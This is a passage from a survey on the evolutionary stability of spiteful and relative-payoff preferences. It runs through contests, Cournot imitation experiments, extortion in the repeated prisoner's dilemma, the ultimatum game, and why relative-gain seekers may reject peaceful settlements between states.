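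The fishers end up poorer once all of them are spiteful, although spite could in principle have made them richer. In *Comparative statics of altruism and spite*, Milchtaich (2012) studies how payoffs change when all members of a group become equally more spiteful, without modelling evolution. In symmetric games, their payoffs can rise only at unstable equilibria, which the players would move away from after a small disturbance. At stable equilibria, a gradual increase in spite lowers everybody's payoff or leaves it unchanged.

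### Contests, where threats win no concessions

In a contest for a prize, a self-interested contestant spends only slightly less against a spiteful opponent than against another self-interested one. *Evolutionarily Stable Preferences in Contests* (Leininger, 2008) pairs a self-interested contestant, which maximizes its own payoff, with a spiteful one, which maximizes its payoff relative to its rival's. If the prize is worth 100, the self-interested contestant spends 22 and expects to gain 11, while the spiteful one spends 44 and expects to gain 22. Two self-interested contestants would each spend 25 and expect to gain 25.

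The relative maximizer thus earns twice as much as its opponent but less than it would have earned without spite. In a population of two, selection favours it because its opponent is its only competitor. In a very large population, selection works against it because most of its competitors earn 25 against each other. Leininger shows that the stable preference in two-player contests is to maximize one's own payoff minus 1/(N − 1) of the opponent's, where N is the size of the population the pairs are drawn from. This fraction is 1 for a population of two, 1/9 for ten and zero for an infinite population.

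Spite disappears in large populations here, so it must come from small numbers and not from commitment. Commitment doesn't help because, at the equilibrium, a slight increase in one contestant's spending leaves the other's best reply unchanged, and a large increase costs more than the resulting concession is worth. Leininger also finds that selection on preferences leads to exactly the same spending as selection on actions. A contestant that wants its opponent to lose does as well as one that spends heavily out of habit, so the small-numbers effect gives no reason to expect one rather than the other.

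An agent can earn more than its opponent even if its preference isn't evolutionarily stable. In two papers published in 2000, Koçkesen, Ok and Sethi examined the advantage that agents who care about others' payoffs can have over agents who care only about their own. Leininger points out that this work shows which type earns more, but not which preferences are evolutionarily stable. In the contest above, the relative maximizer earns more than its opponent in a population of any size, but its preference is stable only in a population of two.

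*Evolutionarily stable in-group favoritism and out-group spite in intergroup conflict* (Konrad and Morath, 2011) applies Schaffer's finite-population condition to a conflict between two groups. It finds that altruism within one's own group combined with spite towards the rival group can be evolutionarily stable.

### If nobody can see the preference

The commitment effect depends on rivals knowing whom they face. Suppose a fisher with a weight of −1/5 meets a self-interested rival that takes it for self-interested too. The rival therefore puts in 4 as usual rather than cutting back. The spiteful fisher puts in 4.2 and earns 15.96, less than the 16 a self-interested fisher would earn.

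In the game of chicken, hidden spite brings no gain either. Self-interested agents cannot identify the spiteful ones, so they choose how often to swerve based on how the whole population plays. As long as spiteful agents are few, the others adjust until two thirds of the rivals an agent meets go straight. Going straight and swerving then both earn 0.67.

Ok and Vega-Redondo, and separately Ely and Yilankaya, showed in 2001 that preferences which change behaviour can evolve in such models only if others know them. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya reached a similar result in 2007 for games with finitely many actions. If nobody can observe preferences, agents in a stable population behave as self-interested agents would. Alger and Weibull extend this to many other games. Possajennikov (1999), in *On Evolutionary Stability of Spiteful Preferences*, found that only selfish preferences are stable under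 incomplete information in the game studied here. The survey's version requires a large population in which agents meet at random, so it rules out spite as a commitment but not spite that arises from small numbers of agents.

Agents may learn each other's preferences through repeated interaction, but they also have reason to mislead each other. In the game of chicken, an agent that pretends to be spiteful gets 4 from every self-interested rival that believes it, and it can still swerve if a rival goes straight. If such pretenders become common, rivals have less reason to give way to any agent that seems spiteful. A preference therefore works well as a commitment only if faking it is harder than having it.

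### Recognizing one's own kind

Even when spite is visible, agents that cooperate with one another can outcompete spiteful ones. Suppose the fishers have all reached a weight of −1/5 and earn 15.63 each. A new type of agent behaves exactly like them when it meets one of them, but fishes less when it meets its own type. Two agents of the new type do best by putting in 3.33 each, which earns each of them 16.67. The new type does as well as the spiteful fishers when it meets them and better when it meets its own type, so it spreads.

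Robson described this possibility in 1990 and called it the "secret handshake". Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya built on it to show that if agents can see each other's preferences, and those preferences can take any form, a stable population must use an efficient strategy. A strategy is efficient if no other strategy would give everyone a higher payoff when they all use it. This result would rule out the spiteful outcome in the fishing game, but the proof covers only games with finitely many actions.

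But efficiency is not sufficient. In the game of chicken, agents would do best if they all swerved and earned 2 each, but an agent visibly committed to going straight could still exploit them.

The handshake is also less of a threat to spite when there are very few agents. The first agent of the new type has nobody to cooperate with, so it earns only as much as the others, and whether a second one appears depends on chance. In a population of two, the type can start cooperating only after it has taken over.

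### Committing to an action instead

An agent doesn't need a spiteful preference to commit itself. It could simply always go straight, or always put in the same effort, regardless of its rival's motives. Most of the early models excluded such agents by assuming that everyone responds rationally to everyone else. DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, add them to the model. (All three worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organization.)

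Spite is profitable when it makes rivals put in less, but a fisher that always puts in 4 never does. A spiteful rival with a weight of −1/5 therefore earns only 15.96 against it, the same as if the spite were hidden. Agents that commit to an action can also persist among spiteful ones. If everyone else has a weight of −1/5, an agent that always puts in 4.17 acts exactly as they do and earns the same 15.63.

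DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, as a result, no strategy in this enlarged model is evolutionarily stable in the strict sense. Two outcomes are "neutrally stable", meaning newcomers can do as well as the existing agents but not better. In one, agents always play the ordinary Nash equilibrium action. In the other, they respond rationally and have the altruistic or spiteful preferences that Possajennikov derived. Selection alone does not favour one outcome over the other, so the earlier models gave too strong a reason to expect spite.

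### The cost of complicated strategies

DiGiovanni and colleagues then take into account that working out a best response to each rival takes more thought than always doing the same thing. If agents only play one game, even a tiny penalty for the extra thought eliminates the rational agents, whether spiteful or not. The only stable strategy is then to play the Nash equilibrium action every time.

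When agents face many different games, an agent with fixed actions has to learn a separate action for each game or use one that does badly in some of them. A rational agent can apply the same weight on its rival's payoff in all of them. If learning each additional action reduces fitness enough, selection favours the rational agent, whose weight can be spiteful or altruistic depending on the games.

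To test this, DiGiovanni and colleagues simulated populations of ten agents playing two versions of Bester and Güth's game over 30 rounds. They set m to 1 and the penalty for being rational to 0.00001. In one set of runs, k was close to zero in half the games. Agents became more spiteful as k in the other half became more negative, and more altruistic as it became more positive. When k in the other half was between −0.1 and 0.1, the weight stayed close to zero or agents used a single fixed action.

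A minority of games can determine the preference that agents apply in all of them. When k was −0.75 in some games and 0.05 in the rest, the population became spiteful even if the strongly negative games were rare. Once these made up about one in ten games, making them more common hardly changed how spiteful the population became. When the values were 0.75 and −0.05, a few strongly positive games made agents altruistic. An agent selected for spite in a few fierce conflicts might therefore also act spitefully in many encounters where spite does no good.

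With k at −0.5 in some games and +0.5 in the others, a cost of 0.0015 per learned number was enough to make rational agents take over in every mix tested. Payoffs at this cost were higher than at any other cost tested when up to 70 per cent of games had the negative k, but close to the lowest when 90 per cent did.

That cost is only about 1 per cent of what a self-interested agent earns in the game with the negative k, but it is 150 times the cost assumed for being rational. DiGiovanni and colleagues acknowledge that the required ratio may look unrealistic, but argue that an agent incurs the cost of rationality once and a further cost for every new habit. This is plausible for animals and people, but nobody has measured either cost. The simulations show that spiteful preferences can survive competition from fixed actions, but not that they usually do, because the experimenters generally set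 the cost per number just high enough for rational agents to win.

The same argument can be used against the secret handshake. An agent needs a more complicated strategy to treat its own kind differently from everyone else. When such agents are rare, they almost never meet each other, so even a small penalty for complexity is enough to keep them from spreading. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove this for a population that always uses the Nash equilibrium action in a single game, and conjecture that something similar holds across many games.

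The reply is weaker in small populations. Among ten agents, two that share a handshake meet each other in one of every nine encounters. In the fishing game, this would raise each one's average payoff by about 0.12 relative to spiteful agents, so the extra loss would have to exceed that to stop them.

### Few rivals or readable motives

Selection can thus favour spite either because there are few competitors or because rivals give way to an agent whose spite they can see. The two effects can be combined in Bester and Güth's game by applying Schaffer's condition to the preferences of N agents who meet in pairs. If motives are readable, the stable weight then satisfies

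k(1 + w)(N − 1 + w) = 2[(N − 1)w + 1].

If motives are hidden, rivals don't respond to them, and the stable weight is −1/(N − 1) whatever k is. Leininger found the same weight for contests. The table compares the two cases.

| Agents (N) | Hidden motives | Readable motives, k = −½ | Readable motives, k = +½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | −0.50 | −0.58 | −0.37 |
| 5 | −0.25 | −0.39 | 0 |
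| 10 | −0.11 | −0.28 | +0.19 |
| 100 | −0.01 | −0.21 | +0.32 |
| Unlimited | 0 | −0.20 | +0.33 |

With only two agents, being able to read each other's motives makes no difference. A concession that benefits both equally doesn't change either one's lead, so selection favours full relative payoff maximization even when the two could help each other. With three or more agents, readable motives make spite stronger if the agents get in each other's way and weaker if they make each other more productive. The break-even number of agents is 1 + 2/k. When k is +½, this number is five, so selection favours spite among fewer than five agents and altruism among more than five. When k is less than 1, the break-even number is always above three, so altruism is never stable in this game with only two or three agents.

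These weights assume that agents care about a fixed multiple of their rival's payoff, and leave out handshakes and fixed actions. Within those limits, the two explanations predict different effects when agents become better at seeing one another's motives. If spite comes only from small numbers, as in Leininger's contests, it should stay the same. If it serves as a commitment, it should increase among agents that compete for the same resource, and concealing motives should reduce it. Ten fishers that could see each other's motives would be about two and a half times as spiteful as ten that could not, while ten business partners would go from mild spite to mild altruism.

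## Do people behave this way, and does it last?

Vega-Redondo's theorem predicts that firms that copy their most profitable rival end up selling at cost. Economists have tested this with students who play the role of firms. The outcome depends on what the students can see and how long they play.

In *Learning in Cournot Oligopoly* (1997), Huck, Normann and Oechssler put 120 students into markets of four firms for 40 rounds. The price was 100 minus total output, and each unit cost 1 to make. Total output would be 99 units if the firms sold at cost, 79.2 at the Nash equilibrium and 49.5 in a cartel. The experimenters varied what the students knew about demand and costs, and about each rival's output and profit.

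| Knowledge of the market | Sees rivals' outputs and profits | Average total output, last 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Full | No | 82.6 |
| Full | Yes | 91.6 |
| None | No | 93.6 |
| Rough | Yes | 96.4 |
| None | Yes | 138.9 |

The first two rows give the cleanest comparison, because those students all had what they needed to work out their most profitable output. Seeing their rivals' profits still led them to produce more (P = 0.023). At these average outputs, a firm earns about 340 per round if it can't see its rivals' profits and about 170 if it can.

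The other rows are weaker evidence for imitation. Students who knew nothing about the market or their rivals also produced more than the Nash amount, so ignorance alone can raise output. Students in the last row lost money in almost every round, and Huck and colleagues suspect that some of them didn't understand the situation.

Few students were pure imitators. Those with full information typically adjusted their output partly towards their most profitable reply, partly towards their rivals' average output, and less strongly towards the output of the most profitable rival. Huck and colleagues think a minority who simply copied the most successful firm may account for the extra output.

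In *Imitation and Belief Learning in an Oligopoly Experiment*, Offerman, Potters and Sonnemans (2002) also varied the information students received, in markets of three firms. They expected one version to encourage students to copy the most successful firm, which leads to the competitive outcome. They expected the other versions to encourage rules that lead to the Nash equilibrium or to collusion. The results largely matched these predictions.

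What a firm copies also depends on whose success it can see. Apesteguia, Huck and Oechssler (2003), in *Imitation*, trace the conflicting predictions of earlier imitation models to their different assumptions about information. In the duopoly described earlier, a firm that expands from 40 to 60 earns 1,200 while its rival earns 800, so the rival has a reason to copy it. But if the expanding firm looks at another market where both firms still produce 40, it sees them earning 1,600 each and learns that expanding was a mistake, even though it earned more than the rival it harmed.

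### From competition to collusion

These experiments lasted about 40 to 60 rounds. *From Imitation to Collusion* (Friedman, Huck and colleagues, 2013) ran 1,200 by shortening each round to four seconds. The 72 students played in markets of two or three firms and met new rivals after rounds 400 and 800. They did not know how output determined profit, but after each round they saw what everyone had produced and earned.

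The price was 120 divided by total output, each unit cost 10 to make, and every firm received an extra 10 per round. Buyers therefore spent 120 in total regardless of output, so the firms' combined profit was highest when each produced the minimum allowed, 0.1 units. The table compares the theoretical outcomes with the students' median output and profit per firm.

| | Two firms: output | Two firms: profit | Three firms: output | Three firms: profit |
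|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling at cost | 6 | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| Nash equilibrium | 3 | 40 | 2.67 | 23.3 |
| Full collusion | 0.1 | 69 | 0.1 | 49 |
| Rounds 1–50 | 4.54 | 23.7 | 3.46 | 16.5 |
| Rounds 401–800 | 0.57 | 63.1 | 2.74 | 21.2 |
| Rounds 801–1,200 | 0.28 | 68.5 | 2.08 | 26.7 |

The first 50 rounds reproduced the earlier results, with output closer to the competitive level than to the Nash equilibrium. Output then fell, and in the duopolies it dropped past the Nash level without settling there and came close to full collusion. Some pairs did worse than the medians indicate, since the average profit in the last 400 duopoly rounds was only 56.6. Output also fell in markets with three firms, but more slowly, and most of these markets stopped well short of full collusion.

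To find out what had changed, Friedman and colleagues fitted a model of how students adjusted their output from one round to the next. In the first 50 rounds, students closed about 60 per cent of the gap between their output and the largest producer's, who also earned the most whenever the price was above cost. In the last 50 rounds, this tendency was no longer statistically significant. Students instead closed about a third of the gap to their rival's output in duopolies, and a little over half of the gap to their rivals' average output in markets of three.

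A student who matches the average output follows a rival's cuts as well as its increases, and when both cut output, both earn more. A student who copies only the largest producer never follows a cut, so the rival's restraint goes unrewarded.

Students also used a reversal rule throughout. They tended to keep changing their output in the same direction while their profit rose, and to turn back when it fell. In the earlier duopoly with a price of 120 minus total output, if only one firm cuts its output from 40 to 39, its profit falls from 1,600 to 1,599, so it turns back. If both firms cut, each earns 1,638 and keeps cutting. Matching keeps the firms moving together, and the reversal rule leads them down towards the cartel output of 30.

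Matching also punishes a firm that breaks away from collusion. When a student raised output during a period of collusion, the rival usually did the same, and both earned low profits for a while before cutting output again. Duopolies returned to collusion faster as the rounds went on. In the first 400 rounds, a spell of collusion between two firms lasted 24 rounds on average, and a spell without it lasted 68. In the last 400 rounds, the averages were 174 and 14.

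The students achieved this without understanding the game very well. In a quiz with cash for correct answers, all 24 participants wrongly thought that producing more than the Nash amount would raise their profit when their rivals produced exactly that amount. But they knew they could gain by breaking from collusion, and they often did so in the last few rounds, when their rivals had little time left to punish them. This suggests that they colluded out of self-interest rather than goodwill towards their rivals.

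### Two firms or four

In this experiment, full collusion required the smallest output that students could choose, which may have made collusion easier to find. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth (2015), in *From Imitation to Collusion*, removed this possible advantage by using the same demand and costs as Huck and colleagues. They ran six markets with two firms each and six with four, and kept the same rivals together for all 1,200 rounds.

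Three of the six pairs reached full collusion and the other three settled near the Nash equilibrium. None of the four-firm markets colluded permanently. Their average output stayed above the Nash level throughout, and three of them hovered near the competitive level. In the last 400 rounds, these firms earned an average of 222 per round, compared with 392 at the Nash equilibrium.

Six markets of each kind is a small sample, but *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* cites several earlier experiments in which two firms also colluded more than four did.

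Having few competitors therefore has two opposite effects. With only two rivals, selection on relative payoff lowers the competitors' payoffs the most, but each can also see who has harmed it and respond. Which effect is stronger depends partly on what happens to those who fall behind. Students who earned less than their rivals stayed in the game and could change their behaviour. A firm that goes bankrupt after 50 rounds cannot learn what the students learned by round 400. The experiments test what happens when people copy success, but they don't cover competition that eliminates the less successful.

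### Overspending in contests

Participants in experimental contests usually spend more than the Nash equilibrium amount. In a 2013 survey of 30 such experiments, the economist Roman Sheremeta found a median excess of 72 per cent. Selection on relative payoff predicts an excess of 100 per cent with two contestants, 50 per cent with three and 33 per cent with four, so it cannot fully explain an excess of 72 per cent in a contest among three or more.

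One possible explanation is that people enjoy winning. If winning a prize of 100 feels like receiving 200, two contestants who don't care about each other's payoffs will spend 50 each, the same as two contestants trying to maximize their relative payoffs. The two motives are easier to tell apart in larger contests. With ten contestants, the same enjoyment of winning would raise each one's spending from 9 to 18, whereas selection on relative payoff would raise it only to 10.

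A worthless prize provides another test, because a contestant who cares only about relative payoff would spend nothing on it. When Sheremeta offered a prize of zero, about 40 per cent of participants still spent something. Enjoyment of winning or confusion could explain this. Mago, Samak and Sheremeta later explained overspending with a model that combined enjoyment of winning with a concern for relative payoff. They also found that people spent less when they could see photographs of their opponents, which neither confusion nor a fixed enjoyment of winning would explain. A concern for relative payoff probably contributes to overspending, but estimates of how much depend heavily on the model.

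### When does reciprocity make restraint pay?

Matching a rival's output discourages the rival from expanding if it cares about its own profit. Suppose that two firms in the earlier duopoly each produce 30 and earn 1,800, and that one of them always matches the other's last output. If the other firm expands to 45, it earns 2,025 in that round and the matching firm earns 1,350. If it then returns to 30 while the matching firm produces 45, it earns 1,350. Its total over the two rounds is 3,375, compared with 3,600 if it had stayed at 30. Remaining at 45 is worse, because both firms then earn 1,350 in every later round.

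The same threat doesn't deter a firm that maximizes relative profit. It takes a lead, here 675, and then gives up 450 in every round to protect it, like the driver who went straight against an imitator in the game of chicken.

Two firms that care only about relative profit gain nothing by moving from the competitive outcome to a cartel, however long they expect to deal with each other, because neither gets ahead. If each firm instead subtracts only half of its rival's profit from its own, the same move is worth 900 per round to each, so they have a reason to agree. The students who learned to collude therefore cannot have cared only about relative profit by the end, whatever they cared about at the start.

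Duersch and colleagues describe an experiment in which people played a Cournot duopoly against computer programs with various learning rules. On average, people easily beat every program except the one that imitated the more successful player.

### Extortion in small populations

An agent can also use reciprocity to stay ahead. In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson described "extortionate" strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by not cooperating, although both would gain if both cooperated. Suppose each agent can give up 1 unit in each round to give the other 3. The extortioner helps five times in seven after its partner helps, and never after its partner refuses.

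Each time the partner helps, it gives up 1 and receives an average of 15/7 in return, a net gain of 1.14. The extortioner receives 3 and gives up an average of 5/7 to help in return, a net gain of 2.29. In the long run the extortioner therefore earns twice as much as its partner, however often the partner helps. A partner that wants to maximize its own payoff should always help, even though this increases the extortioner's lead.

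Extortioners do badly against each other, because they soon stop helping and earn nothing from then on. Their success therefore depends on the size of the population. Suppose everyone is an extortioner except one agent that always helps. The table shows what each earns on average per encounter.

| Agents (N) | Agent that always helps | Each extortioner |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.14 | 2.29 |
| 3 | 1.14 | 1.14 |
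| 5 | 1.14 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 1.14 | 0.25 |

With two agents, selection favours the extortioner. With four or more, it favours the helper, because each extortioner meets the helper too rarely to make up for its fruitless encounters with other extortioners. In general, an extortioner that takes k times as much as its partner has the advantage over a lone helper only if it has fewer than k rivals. This is the same kind of limit as in b > (N − 1)c.

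Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund similarly found in 2013 that extortion does well in small populations, while in larger ones it mainly helps cooperation get started. But it can persist in a large population. If the only alternative is to help unconditionally, extortioners in their example settle at a fifth of a very large population, because unconditional helpers are easy to exploit.

Unlike a price war, extortion can leave both sides better off than they would be without any cooperation. A power that extorts a weaker partner might therefore increase its own lead while still leaving the partner better off than it would be in isolation.

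### Fair offers through spite

Spite can lead to fair treatment. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive amount, but Patra, Zephania and Chakraborty (2025) note in *Prejudice driven spite* that people in experiments often reject unfair offers and make fair ones.

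A responder who rejects an offer of 1 out of 10 loses 1, and the proposer loses 9. By the rule b > (N − 1)c, the rejection improves the responder's relative payoff in any population of fewer than ten. This can help fairness, as in the following example. Each pair plays twice, proposing once each, and offers are either 5 or 1. The table gives the payoff of the type on the left.

| | Meets selfish | Meets spiteful | Meets fair |
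|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish (offers 1, accepts 1) | 10 | 1 | 5 |
| Spiteful (offers 1, rejects 1) | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Fair (offers 5, rejects 1) | 5 | 5 | 10 |

Among three or more selfish agents, a single fair one falls behind because it makes generous offers and receives none. A spiteful agent gets ahead in a population of fewer than ten, and spiteful agents can then take over. But spiteful agents earn nothing from one another, so a fair agent among them does better than they do, and fair agents do better still as they become more common. A population of three to nine agents could therefore move from selfishness through spite to fairness. Fair agents reject low offers, so selfish and spiteful agents can't easily return.

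This fairness can also erode. Agents that make fair offers but would accept low ones do just as well as fair agents while everyone offers 5. If the agents that accept low offers become common by chance, low offers become profitable again.

In another paper published in 2014, Forber and Smead derived fairness from spite in a population where agents meet others unlike themselves more often than chance would produce. Spiteful agents then avoid many of the encounters in which they would hurt each other. (A small population has a mild version of this effect, since no agent can meet itself.)

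Patra, Zephania and Chakraborty ask whether prejudice could replace this pattern of encounters. In their model, the low offer is 10 per cent of the sum and the high offer or demand is 50 per cent. Prejudiced agents offer each other more than these figures and demand less, and the strength of prejudice is the size of this adjustment. In simulated populations of 10 to 100 agents, spite abruptly became dominant once the adjustment reached 20 percentage points.

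The jump occurs because the larger adjustment lets prejudiced spiteful agents make deals with each other. With an adjustment of 15 points, two such agents offer each other 25 per cent but demand 35, so every deal between them fails. With an adjustment of 25 points, they offer 35 per cent and demand 25, so every deal succeeds. They can then keep refusing low offers from outsiders without losing deals among themselves. Like the conditional spite described earlier, this works only if agents can recognise their own kind. Here it benefits the spiteful group without making the population fair.

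In *Stochastic ultimatum game*, Patra, Mandal and Chakraborty (2026) add a depletable resource to the ultimatum game. Its owner repeatedly offers a share to a partner who can harvest it. If they agree, harvesting depletes the resource, and if they don't, it has time to recover. When the resource regrows quickly, fair deals predominate and spite stays rare. When it regrows slowly, agents in large simulated populations often refuse to deal while the resource is depleted and divide it equally once it has recovered. In small populations, chance largely obscures the effect of payoffs.

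Patra and colleagues call the failed deals spiteful because both sides give up a payoff. But refusing can benefit both in the long run. Suppose a full resource yields 1 unit per round and a depleted one yields 0.4. Two agents that divide the harvest equally in every round soon earn only 0.2 each per round. If they refuse to deal whenever the resource is depleted, they harvest a full unit every second round and average 0.25 each per round. An agent concerned only with its own payoff would then also refuse, even though refusing looks spiteful in a single round. If the depleted resource yields more than half a unit, refusing also lowers both agents' long-run payoffs.

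## Would relative-payoff maximizers reject peaceful settlements?

War destroys things that the two sides could have divided. Suppose two powers dispute a territory worth 1. If they fight, power A wins all of it with probability p, and each side loses c from the fighting. A can expect p − c from a war, and B can expect 1 − p − c. If both maximize absolute payoff, A accepts any share of at least p − c, and B concedes any share up to p + c. With even chances of winning and a loss of 0.1 each, A accepts 0.4 or more and B concedes up to 0.6. Both prefer any division between those values to war. This range is 2c wide, which is the total amount the war would destroy.

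This makes war between such powers a puzzle, since there is always a settlement that both would prefer. Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, explain that negotiations can still fail when the two sides know different things about the balance of power, or when nobody can enforce a treaty. A concern for relative payoff instead reduces the number of settlements that both sides prefer to war.

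### How the range shrinks

Suppose each power subtracts a fraction α of the other's payoff from its own. If A receives a share x, it values the settlement at x − α(1 − x). It values war at (p − c) − α(1 − p − c). A therefore prefers the settlement if

x > p − c(1 − α)/(1 + α).

By the same calculation, B prefers any settlement in which A's share is less than p + c(1 − α)/(1 + α). The width of the range is the difference between these limits:

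2c(1 − α)/(1 + α).

The factor 1 − α appears because each power now counts part of the other's losses in war as a benefit. The factor 1 + α appears because a power that concedes territory counts the rival's gain as a further loss, on top of its own.

For a power that maximizes its relative payoff, α is again 1/(N − 1) if the dispute doesn't affect the other powers. The width is then 2c(N − 2)/N. The table uses even chances of winning and a loss of 0.1 for each side.

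| α | Number of powers | Shares for A that both accept | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unlimited | 0.400 to 0.600 | 0.200 |
| 0.1 | 11 | 0.418 to 0.582 | 0.164 |
| 1/3 | 4 | 0.450 to 0.550 | 0.100 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.467 to 0.533 | 0.067 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.500 only | 0 |

With two powers and α = 1, the only settlement both would accept gives each a share equal to its chance of winning, and both are indifferent between that settlement and war. Doubling each side's loss from war to 0.2 doubles the range of acceptable settlements for α = 0.5 to 0.133, but the range for α = 1 remains zero because equal losses don't change the difference between the two powers' payoffs.

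### Small errors and indivisible stakes

When the range of acceptable settlements is wide, the powers can agree even if they somewhat misjudge their chances of winning. Suppose each power overrates its own chance by 4 percentage points, so that A puts its chance at 54 per cent and B puts A's chance at 46 per cent. If both maximize absolute payoff, A demands at least 0.44 of the territory and B concedes up to 0.56, so they can still agree. If α is 0.5, A demands at least 0.507 and B concedes no more than 0.493. They cannot agree, although each expects a higher absolute payoff from splitting the territory equally than from fighting.

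In general, two such powers can settle only if their estimates of A's chance differ by no more than the width of the range. When the width is zero, any overconfidence on either side leads to war unless the other side is equally pessimistic. The powers could try to correct their estimates by sharing what they know, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength. Baliga and Sjöström conclude that no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace when the sides have different information about the balance of power.

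Stakes that come in large pieces cause a similar problem. Suppose the territory consists of ten provinces worth 0.1 each, and A has a 55 per cent chance of winning. Absolute maximizers would both accept a settlement that gives A a share between 0.45 and 0.65, so A can take five or six provinces. If α is 0.5, the acceptable shares run from 0.517 to 0.583, and no whole number of provinces falls in that range. To reach a settlement, the powers would have to split a province or add a payment in some other form.

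If only A is spiteful, the range shrinks only on A's side. With α = 1 for A and 0 for B, and even chances again, A demands at least 0.5 and B still concedes up to 0.6. If they settle halfway, A gets 0.55 instead of 0.5 because its spite acts as a commitment. But if B doesn't know A is spiteful and offers 0.45, which an absolute maximizer would accept, A goes to war. *A Bargaining Theory of Conflict with Evolutionary Preferences* (2017) finds this trade-off when selection acts on preferences about conflict: being "irrationally" tough wins better bargains but also leads to more wasteful conflict.

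### When selection favours rejecting a settlement

In Konrad and Morath's model of war, selection can produce such demands. An even number of players, n, meet in random pairs. Each pair is offered a fixed division of a prize worth 1. The players can accept or reject the division but can't renegotiate it. Rejection makes war more likely. In a war, both players choose how much to spend, and a player's chance of winning depends on its spending multiplied by its fighting strength. The two players' strengths add up to 1. In equilibrium both spend the same amount, so a player with strength b wins with probability b.

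At the Nash equilibrium, each player spends b(1 − b) if there is a war. Its expected payoff from fighting is therefore b², and it accepts any larger share. Under the finite-population ESS, the lowest share it accepts is

b[1 + (n − 2)b]/(n − 1).

For equally strong players, this gives the following results.

| Players (n) | Lowest share a player accepts | Divisions both accept |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | Equal split only |
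| 4 | 0.33 | 0.33 to 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 0.28 to 0.72 |
| Unlimited (Nash) | 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.75 |

Suppose one of four players is offered a 0.3 share of the prize. In a war, each side would spend a third of the prize and could expect to end up with 0.17. By fighting, the player gives up 0.13 and its opponent loses 0.53, which is four times as much. Fighting therefore passes the test b > (N − 1)c, which requires the opponent to lose more than three times as much as the player. With only two players, a war uses up the whole value of the prize, but each player would still rather fight than accept 0.49.

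Players spend more under the ESS, which makes peace more attractive and partly offsets their spite. Replacing c in the earlier formula with this higher level of spending gives exactly Konrad and Morath's range.

War in this model also depends on the settlement terms being fixed. With four or more players, there are always divisions that both sides prefer to fighting, and players who could negotiate freely with full information should be able to find one. Spite makes an agreement harder to reach, but still possible. Konrad and Morath suggest that governments might acquire spiteful strategies by imitating more successful governments, so these strategies could spread without warlike states conquering the others.

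### Unequal strength

A stronger player demands a larger share. In Konrad and Morath's example, four players meet in pairs, and one member of a pair is twice as strong as the other. At the Nash equilibrium, both accept any division that gives the stronger player a share between 0.44 and 0.89. Under the ESS, that share must be between 0.52 and 0.81. An equal split would therefore be acceptable to absolute-payoff maximizers but not to relative-payoff maximizers. If these were the only two players, the ESS would require the stronger one to receive exactly two thirds.

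Konrad and Morath conclude that unequal strength doesn't make war more likely if settlements reflect that inequality. Powell (1996) makes the related argument that the probability of war between states in general depends on the gap between the existing division of benefits and the distribution of power. When the gap is small, the possible gains from fighting are too small to outweigh the losses. But if two relative-payoff maximizers would lose equally from fighting, those losses don't deter either of them, so even a small gap is a reason to fight. Every change in relative strength would then require a new settlement.

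Unequal strength can also cause conflict without spite. *Bargaining and Conflict with Up-front Investments* (Schaller and Skaperdas, 2019) considers players who spend resources, for example on arms, before they bargain or fight. If one player is much stronger, the two may invest less when they expect to fight than when they expect to bargain. Before investing, a player may therefore prefer conflict, although bargaining would be more efficient once both have invested.

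### Loyalty and hostility between groups

A state at war depends on many people, each of whom may prefer to leave the fighting to others. Konrad and Morath address this problem in their 2012 model of in-group favouritism, in which two groups of n members compete and each member chooses how much to spend on the contest. A group's chance of winning is its share of total spending, and each of its members receives the same prize if it wins. Members weight each fellow member's payoff by a and each rival's payoff by −s. Nobody can see anyone else's weights.

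Suppose there are two members in each group and the prize is 100 per member. Self-interested members each spend 12.5, but the evolutionarily stable amount is 16.7. Either loyalty or hostility can make up the difference. The stable combinations satisfy

a = 1/[(2n − 1)(n − 1)] − ns/(n − 1),

which for groups of two is a = 1/3 − 2s. Members might give their partner's payoff a weight of one third and be indifferent to their rivals, or subtract a sixth of each rival's payoff and be indifferent to their partner. A mixture of the two, such as a weight of one sixth for the partner and one twelfth against each rival, leads to the same spending.

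Both weights approach zero as the groups grow. In groups of 100, the stable amount is only half a per cent more than self-interested members would spend. This mechanism would not make the citizens of large states noticeably spiteful. The small-numbers argument applies to such states only if selection acts on governments or on states as a whole.

The Max Planck Society's *How group loyalty and helpfulness determine our conflict behavior* (2025) describes a study that measured people's tendency to help their own group separately from their tendency to disadvantage outsiders. The researchers found that the two are related, and that people's attitudes to another group depend on how threatening it seems. Hostility that varies with perceived threat may have more to do with security than with a fixed desire for others to do worse.

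### Relative gains without spite

Security is central to a long dispute in international relations over whether states seek absolute or relative gains. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, writes that neoliberal institutionalists emphasize the prospects for cooperation and assume that states care mainly about absolute gains, while structural realists emphasize the prospects for conflict and assume that states care largely about relative gains.

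Joseph Grieco, a realist, attributes the concern to a desire to survive. In a passage quoted by the Open University, he argues that states are sensitive to any loss of relative capabilities because their security ultimately depends on those capabilities. Kenneth Waltz adds that two sides will not cooperate, even for large gains to both, while each fears how the other will use its new capabilities.

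Suppose states A and B each have a strength of 100, and a trade deal would add 10 to A's strength and 30 to B's. Later they will divide a disputed region in proportion to their strength. Without the deal, A would get half. With the deal, A would have 110 of the combined strength of 240, so it would get 45.8 per cent. If the region is worth 400, A would gain 10 from the trade but lose about 17 when they divide the region. It therefore rejects the deal, although it cares only about its own total.

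For small gains in this example, A must gain half a unit to make up for each unit that B gains. A acts as if α were one half, the value for a relative maximizer among three powers. A power with foresight can therefore refuse the same settlements that a spiteful one would.

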